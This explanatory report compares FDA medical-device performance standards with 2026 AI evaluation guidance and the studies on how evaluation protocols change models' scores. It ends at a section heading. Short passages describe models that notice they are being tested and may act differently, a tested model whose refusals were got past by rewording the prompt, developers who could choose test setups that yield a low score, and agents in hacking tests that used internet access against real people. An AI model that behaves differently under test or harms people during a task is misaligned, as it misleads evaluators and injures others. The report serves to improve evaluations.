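The FDA routinely replaces old versions of the standards it recognizes. In its August 2026 notice, it replaced an older version with a newer one in 29 entries, withdrew two standards without replacing them, and added 35 that it had never recognized before. But updates can be slow. The notice replaced the FDA's recognized version of ISO 23500-3, on water for dialysis, with an edition from April 2024, more than two years earlier. Manufacturers may have been able to use that edition before the notice, because they can rely on a recognition as soon as it appears in the FDA's online database.

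Standards can also cite outdated editions of other standards. In the IEC 60601 family, committees typically revise the general documents before the device-specific ones that refer to them, so a standard for infusion pumps might cite an old edition of the electromagnetic tests. In such cases, the FDA lets manufacturers use the most recent edition of the general document that it has recognized.

Revising a standard does not affect devices that the FDA has already cleared or approved. Such a device can stay on the market even if the FDA later withdraws the standard. It can also serve as a "predicate", meaning that a manufacturer can compare a new device to it in a type of premarket submission called a 510(k). However, the manufacturer of the new device cannot rely on a declaration of conformity to the withdrawn version, and the FDA will probably recommend using the current one.

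The European Union was stricter than the FDA about the fourth edition of IEC 60601-1-2. According to NTS's *Changes for Medical Equipment IEC 60601-1*, products still in production after 31 December 2018 had to be tested against the new edition's broader requirements, and some might need redesign. The FDA's approach spares manufacturers repeated testing, but it also lets a company keep making and selling a device that has passed only an outdated test.

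### The limits of conformity

Conformity to recognized standards usually satisfies only part of the requirements for a premarket submission. A device may raise questions that no recognized standard addresses, or a regulation may require more information than the standard does. Some submissions need data from animal tests or clinical studies. For example, an infusion pump could pass every recognized electrical safety test, but those tests would not show whether nurses can program the right dose. The FDA therefore evaluates the submission as a whole, even when every declaration of conformity in it is sound.

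A standard is particularly useful to the FDA when it serves as a complete performance standard for a specific device, according to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. Where no such standard exists, the FDA can set the required results itself, either in a mandatory performance standard or through its Safety and Performance Based Pathway.

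## How the FDA has set required results for devices

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 called on the FDA to set required results, known as performance standards, for hundreds of types of device. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, needed only general controls like rules on labelling and manufacturing. Class II, which came to include X-ray machines and condoms, was for devices that general controls could not make safe enough, but that were understood well enough for the FDA to write a performance standard. Class III devices, the riskiest, needed individual approval. A risky or life-supporting device also belonged in Class III if there was not enough information to write a standard for it.

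### Two decades without a standard

The FDA issued its first mandatory performance standard under section 514, for electrode lead wires, in May 1997, after more than 20 years without issuing any. Kahan (1996), in *FDA Regulatory Programs*, counted one, for infant apnea monitors, among about 1,100 types of Class II device, but the FDA had only proposed that standard and later withdrew the proposal.

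One reason for the delay was the 13-step procedure that Leflar (1989) described in *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation*. The FDA had to invite requests to reclassify the device, consult a panel if it received one, invite existing standards or offers to write one, and publish its reasons if it rejected them all. It then had to propose a regulation, take public comments, possibly consult an advisory committee, issue a final regulation and possibly defend it in court. Leflar expected this process to be much more complicated than the FDA's rulemaking on the minimum peanut content of peanut butter, which had taken 12 years.

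The FDA had also put too many devices in Class II. By Leflar's count, 840 of the first 1,588 types the agency classified went into that class. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that writing standards for all Class II products would take 120 years. By 1989 the FDA had taken the first step toward standards for 11 devices and had arranged for someone to start writing one of them. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) also blames a lack of resources.

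In 1980 the FDA adopted a policy of endorsing voluntary standards instead of writing its own. Industry and consumer groups both objected, the agency's own lawyers advised against it, and the FDA withdrew the policy in 1985. Congress authorized something similar in 1997, when it created the system for recognizing standards.

In 1973, before the law passed, Senator Gaylord Nelson had raised a different objection, that standards would be pointless because products would change before the standards could be written. The FDA's early record doesn't show whether he was right, because the agency never finished a standard that a new product could have made obsolete.

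Without standards, the FDA regulated Class II devices much like Class I devices, apart from inspecting their manufacturers. Inspections can catch manufacturing defects but not design flaws. Leflar cites the esophageal obturator airway, which ventilates patients during emergency resuscitation. Critics alleged that even a well-made one could not keep most patients alive. The law relied on required results to deal with such problems and provided little else for Class II.

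### Special controls

Congress changed the definition of Class II in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*. The class now covers devices for which there is enough information to establish "special controls". These include performance standards, surveillance after a device goes on sale, patient registries, guidelines, recommendations and other actions the FDA considers necessary. The FDA has to issue a performance standard only if it decides one is needed for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For a device that supports or sustains life, the FDA must identify any necessary special controls and describe how they provide adequate assurance.

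Guidelines and registries let the FDA regulate a device before anyone could justify a required result for it. A guideline can recommend a test without setting a passing score, and a registry can reveal harms that no laboratory test measures. However, guidelines are easier to ignore than a mandatory standard.

The 1990 Act also shortened the procedure for writing standards, but the procedure is still demanding. The FDA must publish a proposal that justifies the standard and describes the risk it should reduce, then allow at least 60 days for comments. The final standard normally cannot take effect until a year after publication.

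### What a performance standard must contain

Under section 514 of the U.S. Code version of the Act, every performance standard must include provisions that give reasonable assurance of a device's safe and effective performance. Where necessary for that purpose, it must also include:

- requirements for the device's construction, components, ingredients and properties, and its compatibility with power systems
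- provisions for testing the device, on a sample basis or, if necessary, one by one
- provisions for measuring its performance characteristics
- a requirement that the results of specified tests show conformity with the standard
- restrictions on sale and distribution, within limits set elsewhere in the Act

The standard must also prescribe labelling where appropriate. The FDA can require testing by its own staff, or by someone it directs, only if there is no more practicable way to ensure that devices meet the standard.

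A "performance standard" under section 514 is broader than one under OMB's definition because it can specify how to build a device as well as what the device must achieve. Where testing is necessary, the regulation that sets the standard must also provide for the test and require a result that shows conformity. Section 514 does not mention measurement uncertainty, so the FDA would have to choose a decision rule for each standard. The section requires periodic evaluation of each standard in light of new medical, scientific or technological data, but sets no interval.

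### Electrode lead wires

Electrode lead wires connect electrodes on a patient's skin to the cable of a monitor. Some had exposed metal pins that could plug into a power cord or wall outlet. Between 1985 and 1994, 24 infants and children received large electric shocks from lead wires or cables, and five died, according to the FDA's *Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires and Patient Cables* (1997).

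Before setting the standard, the FDA issued warnings, and from 1985 it stopped clearing home apnea monitors with unprotected wires. In 1989 it extended this policy to all apnea monitors. But hospitals could still attach old wires, or wires from other companies, to a safe monitor. In 1993 a 12-day-old infant was electrocuted in a hospital that had bought its monitor with protected wires. Staff were using an unprotected cable from a second manufacturer and electrodes from a third. The final standard therefore applies to the wires and cables, not to the monitors.

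For lead wires, the FDA adopted part of an existing international standard, IEC 601-1. The wires must be unable to make contact with hazardous voltages. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) bases compliance on inspection and on the test methods in the same clause of IEC 601-1, so the rule sets both the test method and the required result. Manufacturers had one year to comply for wires used with the ten riskiest kinds of device, and three years for the rest. Wires that do not comply are considered adulterated.

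This threshold was unusually easy to set, yet the standard came 12 years after the first reported accidents. The cause of the injuries was known, manufacturers already sold safe connectors, and a standards body had agreed on the wording. The requirement was also simply that a pin could not touch a live part, so there was no number to argue about.

### Infant apnea monitors

An infant apnea monitor sounds an alarm when a baby stops breathing. The FDA put breathing monitors in Class II in 1982 and began work on a standard for infant monitors in 1983. It gave a grant to an outside research institute in 1988, but the institute's draft left out some performance requirements, so the FDA wrote its own. It published two drafts in 1989 and a formal proposal in 1995, covering alarms, battery backup, electromagnetic tests and resistance to spills, among other things.

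More than 100 comments followed. One commenter estimated that compliance would cost more than $100 million. Many comments were about definitions, including what counts as a "breath" and as "cessation of breathing". These definitions matter because manufacturers cannot apply a required alarm time unless they know when to start timing.

The FDA (2000) withdrew the proposal 18 years after the original classification. By then, fewer infants were at risk. Deaths from sudden infant death syndrome had fallen from 4,891 in 1992 to 2,529 in 1998, as more parents put babies to sleep on their backs. Reports to the FDA since 1992 linked 22 deaths to the use of infant and child monitors, but the agency found only two in which a device problem was thought to have caused or contributed to the death. Standards bodies had also written alternatives to the proposal.

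The monitors had improved as well. About 90% of the hospital systems in use already complied with the proposed standard. The FDA believed that most home monitors cleared after November 1993 also met most of it, because its reviewers had been using similar criteria from a non-binding guidance document. Nelson's prediction was partly right. The products did change before the FDA finished the standard, but in the direction the agency wanted, and the guidance may have helped. The FDA chose guidance as the special control for these monitors and issued the final version, *Apnea Monitors*, in 2002.

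### The Safety and Performance Based Pathway

A manufacturer that files a 510(k) must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, often by testing the two side by side. Under the FDA's voluntary *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* (2019), the manufacturer can instead show that the new device meets performance criteria the agency has chosen. It must still name a predicate to show that the new device has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

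The pathway covers only well-understood types of device, and a device must meet every criterion for its type. If it cannot, the manufacturer has to use another kind of 510(k). The FDA publishes separate guidance for each type, listing the criteria and, where feasible, recommended test methods. Manufacturers may use a different method, but must then submit the protocol and the underlying data.

The FDA's *Magnetic Resonance (MR) Receive-only Coil* (2020) is a good example. These coils pick up the radio signals from which an MRI scanner makes images. The guidance covers air-cooled coils for general diagnostic imaging, and excludes coils that go inside the body or are meant for diagnosing a particular disease. It has eight tests, including these six:

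| Property | Required result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Above 130 for 1.5-tesla coils; above 215 for 3-tesla coils | One of four recognized standards |
| Image non-uniformity | Below 50% in the worst case | One of four recognized standards |
| Surface temperature | Below 41°C, in normal use and when unplugged | NEMA MS 14 |
| Electrostatic discharge | Pass at 8 kilovolts on contact and up to 15 through air | IEC 60601-1-2 |
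| Clinical image quality | A qualified physician finds the images good enough for diagnosis | Review of sample images |
| Decoupling circuit | Present | Inspection of circuit diagrams |

The other two tests cover general electrical and mechanical safety, and biocompatibility. The decoupling circuit is a design requirement, and the physician's judgement is subjective, so numerical limits are not enough even for this well-understood device.

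The FDA applies the signal-to-noise limit to the lowest value across all the coil's elements, imaging planes and anatomical regions, so excellent images of most of the body do not make up for a poor image elsewhere. For image uniformity, the FDA excludes methods that produce a grey-scale map, because their results are hard to assess simply and objectively. Setting a threshold can therefore rule out otherwise acceptable ways of measuring.

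The FDA based the limits for signal-to-noise ratio and uniformity on measurements from earlier 510(k) submissions, without which it could not have set them. It also asks manufacturers for a summary of their results, even when they declare conformity to a test standard, so that it can keep the criteria up to date.

Limits of this kind reflect what marketed coils achieve, not necessarily what patients need. The Institute of Medicine had pointed out that finding a new device substantially equivalent to an earlier one generally does not involve evaluating the safety or effectiveness of either. If a whole generation of devices shares a weakness, a threshold based on their performance may allow new devices to have it too.

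The FDA's list of device types for the pathway has ten entries:

- spinal plating systems
- non-spinal metallic bone screws and washers
- magnetic resonance receive-only coils
- skin electrodes for recording
- conventional Foley catheters
- fracture fixation plates
- surgical sutures
- denture base resin
- facet screw systems, which are used in the spine
- soft daily-wear contact lenses

Most of these are simple products with a long history. The FDA intends to add more types and review the criteria periodically. As with recognized standards, changes to the criteria do not undo earlier clearances, although the FDA can act separately on a safety concern.

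### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a device can be accurate on average but less accurate for people with dark skin.

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommended a test in which healthy volunteers breathe air with reduced oxygen while researchers compare the device's readings with blood samples. The measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error:

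A_rms = √(average of (device reading − blood measurement)²)

For an ordinary fingertip device, the limit was 3 percentage points. The guidance called for at least ten volunteers. At least two of them or 15%, whichever was greater, had to be "darkly pigmented". It did not define that term with a skin-tone scale.

A device could pass this test and still work badly for some patients. Suppose its root-mean-square error is 2 points for eight volunteers with lighter skin and 5 points for two with darker skin, with the same number of readings from each person. The overall error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9 points, which is within the limit. If a third of the volunteers had darker skin, the overall error would be about 3.3 points and the same device would fail. The calculation also doesn't distinguish readings that are too high from those that are too low. High readings are especially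 dangerous because they can make a patient who needs oxygen look well.

Evidence from hospitals suggested that this was a real problem. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) examined cases where the oximeter showed a saturation of 92% to 96%. Blood tests showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. These patients were ill, unlike the volunteers in the FDA's recommended test, so the make-up of the test group may not explain the whole difference.

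In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed testing each device on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter from each of three bands of the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. If exactly a quarter were in the darkest band and everyone else had the lighter-skin error, the hypothetical device would score 3.04 points and narrowly fail. A slightly better device could pass and still be much less accurate for people with dark skin. The draft therefore also proposed comparing a device's accuracy across skin tones, which adds a required result that a device cannot meet through a good overall average alone.

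## What current AI test-method documents fix

The FDA could propose limits for pulse oximeters because laboratories already had an established way to measure the devices' errors. Dangerous-capability evaluation has no equivalent yet. Several documents on AI testing came out in 2026, mostly from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They mainly advise evaluators on how to design, run and report a test, and let evaluators choose which test to use.

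### NIST's guides to benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2, the draft that NIST released in January, covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. Of its nine practices, two deal with defining an objective and selecting benchmarks, four with running the evaluation, and three with analysing and reporting the results.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the draft's main recommendations. Evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or through a proxy. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST considers whether to allow internet access a particularly important choice, because a model might look up the answers. It regards benchmarks as most suitable for structured tasks with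 verifiable answers, and less suitable for subjective tasks or tasks that involve people.

The draft does not set many of the numbers. For instance, it presents the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also labels some practices as "emerging", including releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour. The comment period closed on 31 March. The network's guide still cited the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

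NIST AI 800-3, which is final, deals with the statistics. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in their scores. One way to reduce uncertainty is to run each question several times, but how much this helps depends on the model. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is roughly

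√((B + W/k) / n)

where B is the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Take a model that scores 50% on a test of 200 questions. If it has a 50% chance on every question, then B is 0 and W is 0.25, so the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points with one attempt to 1.6 with five. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, then B is 0.25 and W is 0, and the standard error stays at 3.5 points however many attempts it gets.

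Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. These can estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the probability p of a correct answer follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 would correctly answer 73% of questions of difficulty 0 and 50% of questions of difficulty 1. This method gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the questions.

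NIST also used the difficulty estimates to compare how hard models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with how hard the question writers thought it was. The two were only weakly related. A committee therefore cannot assume that questions labelled "expert" will be harder for a model than questions labelled "undergraduate".

NIST does not prescribe any one of these methods, because the best choice depends on the evaluator's goals and data. Under guarded acceptance, however, a model that scores near a threshold might pass with the narrower interval and fail with the wider one on the same answers.

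### One evaluation under the network's guide

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on AI 800-2. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It excludes safeguard tests, human uplift studies and most of the problems specific to agent tasks, so it covers in detail only the simplest of the common types of evaluation.

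Suppose a government hires a laboratory to find out how much a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The laboratory first writes down that objective. It then defines the construct, the specific ability it will measure, as finding exploitable flaws in short pieces of source code. It notes that this construct doesn't include breaking into a live system, and explains why finding flaws matters for real attacks.

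The laboratory next surveys existing benchmarks. Several models score above 95% on one, so it is saturated. Another has 400 questions and a best score of 60%. The laboratory reads some of these questions, checks how well human experts do on them, and considers whether they were in the model's training data. They may have been, since they have been public for a year. There is no settled way to correct for this, and NIST lists the effect of overlap between training and test data among its open questions about measurement.

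The laboratory then designs the protocol. The questions call for written explanations, so a second model will grade the answers. The laboratory follows the network's rule of thumb, using about 300 questions for tuning and keeping about 100 for the final run. During tuning, the tested model refuses to answer a fifth of the questions. The laboratory rewords the prompt and records what it changed, why, and the effect on the score.

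The laboratory does a small trial run before the full one to catch errors. The transcripts show that the model found several answers on a website, so the laboratory turns off internet access. The score is also well below the one the developer reported. The laboratory finds that the company hosting the model is serving a compressed version that performs worse, so it switches to another host.

In a few transcripts, the model remarks that it is probably being tested. The network advises evaluators to report such remarks, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The network adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

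In the final run, the model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 72%. The network put the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope, so the government still needs a threshold and a decision rule to decide what to do about this result.

The guide also leaves many choices to the laboratory:

| Choice | The network's advice | What the evaluator decides |
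|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Check its relevance, difficulty, quality and possible overlap with training data | Which benchmark to use |
| Number of questions | Use a power analysis where possible | How precise the result must be |
| Attempts per question | Run several | How many |
| Reasoning effort | Match it to the objective and report it | The level |
| Safeguards | Justify and record the setting | On or off |
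| Repeated attempts | Combine them in a way that fits the construct | Average, majority or any success |
| Model grader | Compare its grades with human ones | How closely they must agree |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the laboratory combines repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each question on any attempt and gets five attempts at each. Its expected score is 40% if the laboratory averages the attempts, 32% if a majority must succeed, and 92% if one success is enough. All three methods are consistent with the guide if the laboratory chooses one that fits its objective and reports it.

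### Comparability and elicitation

The hardest choice is how much of the protocol to keep the same for every model. The network separates scoring the answers from obtaining them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, marking schemes and graders. How strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They should stay constant if the question is whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model. But if the evaluator wants to find out what each model is capable of, a shared prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do.

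For example, suppose models C and D score 45% and 35% with the same prompt, and 48% and 60% after a week of tuning for each. If a policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, neither model reaches that threshold with the shared prompt, but D does after tuning. The shared prompt also makes C look more capable than D. Shared tools can cause the same problem, since a model trained to edit files with one program may do badly with another.

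The tuned scores are better evidence of what the models can do, but they are harder to compare. D may have scored higher partly because a more skilful engineer worked on it. A standards committee also cannot specify the best prompt for a future model.

A standard could instead fix the amount of elicitation. It might require 40 hours of an engineer's time and the same computing budget for each model, with more work if the score is still rising at the end. Evaluators could commit to this plan before they get access to the model, which the network calls preregistration and considers best practice. They would then follow the same procedure to find prompts for each model, though the prompts themselves would differ. An expert can still achieve more in 40 hours than a beginner can, so the standard would also need to cover the evaluators' skills.

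The network sets no such minimum. It says many outside evaluators have limited resources, and leaves open whether less demanding versions of an evaluation count as good practice. This is reasonable for a small laboratory that wants to learn something useful about a model. It is less suitable for a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards, because a developer that wants a low score could also use the less demanding version.

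Keeping the scoring the same also takes work. The network allows evaluators to refine a marking scheme after seeing early answers, because open-ended questions can produce unexpected responses. If a laboratory changes the scheme while testing D, it has to regrade C's answers before comparing the two.

### Criticism from Princeton

In a Princeton University comment, researchers argued that NIST's draft focuses too much on accuracy and too little on reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

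They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes when conditions change
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

Surprisingly, agents often coped with a broken connection or a malformed response but failed when someone worded the same request differently, which an average score does not show.

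The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They also wanted evaluators to vary the wording and conditions of tasks, ask agents how confident they are, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They suggested that reliability thresholds could inform deployment decisions, as they do in aviation.

The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, and one shows that reliability is hard to measure. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, contained grading errors, so an agent could be marked overconfident for a confident, correct answer. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

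There are also strong reasons to repeat runs when testing for dangerous capabilities, but a reliability threshold would often be a poor fit. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds needs it to work nearly every time, while a hacker may need only one success, so a very unreliable model could still be dangerous.

When NIST released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so a revised version may be the first sign of its response. The network's July guide partly addresses the problem by recommending several attempts per question, mainly to reduce uncertainty, and by referring evaluators of AI agents to the Princeton group's research paper.

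### Custom evaluations and uplift studies

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives evaluators even more freedom. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The August draft, numbered NIST AI 200-2, applies to many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. It sets out a four-stage method for turning an organization's own objectives into a custom assessment. "Events" and "Tools" make up the assessment and produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organization wants to measure.

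In *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, described the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warned companies not to treat it as a checklist, because they could complete a process without understanding the evaluation.

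That flexibility is useful to a hospital choosing software for its own patients, but it is a disadvantage when several AI developers share a threshold, because two developers could follow all four stages and produce tests that have nothing in common.

NIST also has a programme that works in nearly the opposite way. It tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will initially focus on large vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

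The newest document, NIST SP 2400-801, is a draft on uplift studies released on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. It covers a type of evaluation that the network's guide leaves out and whose protocol is especially hard to standardize. An uplift study needs rules about who takes part, how long they have, and what help the control group gets. In METR's pilot, for example, the speed-up could have been much larger if the control group had used only web search instead of an older AI model. A threshold such as "no more than twice as fast" would therefore need to specify what help the control group gets.

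### Appendix 3 of the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a set of requirements. As the network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a flaw in the test, such as leaked answers. External validity means the result carries over to real conditions. Reproducibility means another team can repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

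These requirements concern the quality of the evidence but do not amount to a protocol. Two developers could meet all three with different questions, prompts and computing budgets, and their scores would not be comparable.

The requirements can also conflict. A test with a fixed prompt and no tools is easy for another team to reproduce, but real attackers can change their prompts and use any tools. A long attempt by experts to get the most out of a model is more realistic, but another team might not discover the same techniques. Detailed records help because the second team can at least rerun the prompts that worked.

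### From guidance to a standard

A laboratory can follow the guides from NIST and the network, but declaring that it conforms to them would mean little. The network asks evaluators to balance the number of attempts against their budget. A laboratory that ran two attempts per question and one that ran twenty could both say they had done this. If the network instead required at least five attempts per question, an inspector could check whether a laboratory had complied.

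The Box Commons, an organization that supports independent credentials for AI agents, raised a similar objection in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It pointed out that the draft does not explain how its nine practices apply when someone uses the results for certification. In its view, certification needs defined pass/fail thresholds, independent evaluators and a secure record of who handled the evidence. It also noted that the draft does not discuss how often to repeat an evaluation, or which model changes should trigger a new one. For medical devices, the FDA deals with some of these issues through recognition and accreditation, which are separate from the test methods. NIST could likewise leave them to other documents.

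Some of the network's advice would be easy to turn into requirements. The network recommends giving each evaluation a version number, such as 1.0.0, and changing the first digit when the design changes significantly. A law or company policy could then cite an exact version, as the FDA does when it recognizes a standard. It could also require evaluators to keep full logs and use separate questions for tuning and reporting, and an inspector could check both.

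Under a pilot project that began in 2025, NIST writes "zero drafts" and submits them to standards bodies as proposals for formal standards. The standards body can then change the text. The first draft NIST released, in July 2026, is about documenting models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

NIST also plans a zero draft on testing. The *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are not yet mature. NIST describes the proposed document as an overarching framework that would help people design suitable tests, and wants it to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

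ISO/IEC already supplies some of the vocabulary. NIST's benchmark draft takes its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 document on trustworthiness. That document also defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For a dangerous-capability test, someone would still have to specify those conditions. If a standards body keeps the structure of NIST's outline, a developer might be able to conform to the main text without running any particular test.

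## How far results depend on the test, and how tests age

Current guidance leaves many choices to evaluators, which matters because studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's score often differs a great deal between reasonable protocols. Running the same model in different software can move its score by 20 percentage points, and a computing budget large enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next. Other choices that seem important have sometimes made no measurable difference.

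### Computing budget

Language models process text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the usual caps are too low. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

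Each model did ten runs of each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half, only that the system had saved the answer.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, models could use 10 million tokens per run instead of the usual 1 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they could use 5 million instead of 64,000. The researchers also analysed earlier AISI data from two hacking tests. One has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find text hidden in a computer system. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated network, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

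Larger budgets raised scores substantially on the hacking tests, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, but the gains were weaker on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate models' abilities more with each generation.

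The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs joint exercises in which several national institutes test the same models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds no later ones. Some members have since worked in pairs. Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). NIST also lists a UK–US assessment of the hacking abilities of the model Kimi K3.

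The July 2025 exercise is the most useful for comparing protocols, because the institutes changed one setting at a time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two openly available models, called E and F. The models had ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

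Doubling the cap to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and the gains from extra tokens had already become small before 1 million. Model E used its whole budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating unproductive steps, so running out of tokens didn't show that the budget was too small.

The two studies are compatible if weaker models stop making progress before they run out of tokens. Seah and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for more capable models. A committee that relied on that result could have set the limit for hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens, whereas the limits in the AISI data were 20 and 40 times higher.

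In the 2025 exercise, the institutes also used a single set of runs at a high token cap to estimate scores at every lower cap. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used, then counted only the successes that fell within a given lower cap. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of scores across caps instead of a single score.

Even a total number of tokens doesn't fully specify a budget, because a model could spend 10 million tokens on one long run or on ten shorter ones. Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment that keeps its earlier changes.

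### Repeated attempts and randomness

The 2025 exercise also shows, with real figures in place of the invented ones used earlier, how much a score depends on the way an evaluator counts repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten is enough, and none do if every attempt must succeed, so the choice of rule alone moves model F's score by 57 percentage points. Model E had 39 such tasks, and its score moves by 49 points.

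The uncertainty in the average scores fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, affected only one of the two models. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, model E tried far more varied approaches to the Intercode tasks, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's score barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. A standard that fixed one temperature for all models could therefore disadvantage some of them. Seah and colleagues suggest trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.

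### Agent software and tools

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes it information and decides when it should stop. Published scores often name only the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, give scores for the same models in different harnesses:

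| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | PolyWorkBench | 61.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 69.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | PolyWorkBench | 66.6% | 79.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | PolyWorkBench | 78.1% | 79.0% |

The harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% and GLM-5.1 scored 78.5%. In OpenAI's Codex, Opus 4.8 scored 69.8% and GLM-5.1 scored 78.1%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard on which one model's score differed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. By comparison, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress.

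These benchmarks cover ordinary work, not dangerous capabilities, but agents in hacking tests need the same kind of software. A developer that wanted a low score could choose a harness that suited its model badly, and a reader who saw only the model's name couldn't tell.

Smaller changes may matter less. In the 2025 exercise, neither changing the instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect on success. The tool result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the institutes removed only the models' direct access to one of two programming tools. Both languages remained installed on the machine and could do many of the same jobs. The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. Model F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks within 125,000 tokens, while neither model solved much more than 5% of Cybench within 150,000.

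Evaluators sometimes have to change tools for reasons unrelated to measurement. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests, because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had resumed most testing with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new controls make testing safer, but a model may score lower under them than it would have before. Anyone comparing it with a model tested before August needs to know which rules applied to each.

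### Broken machines and unreliable graders

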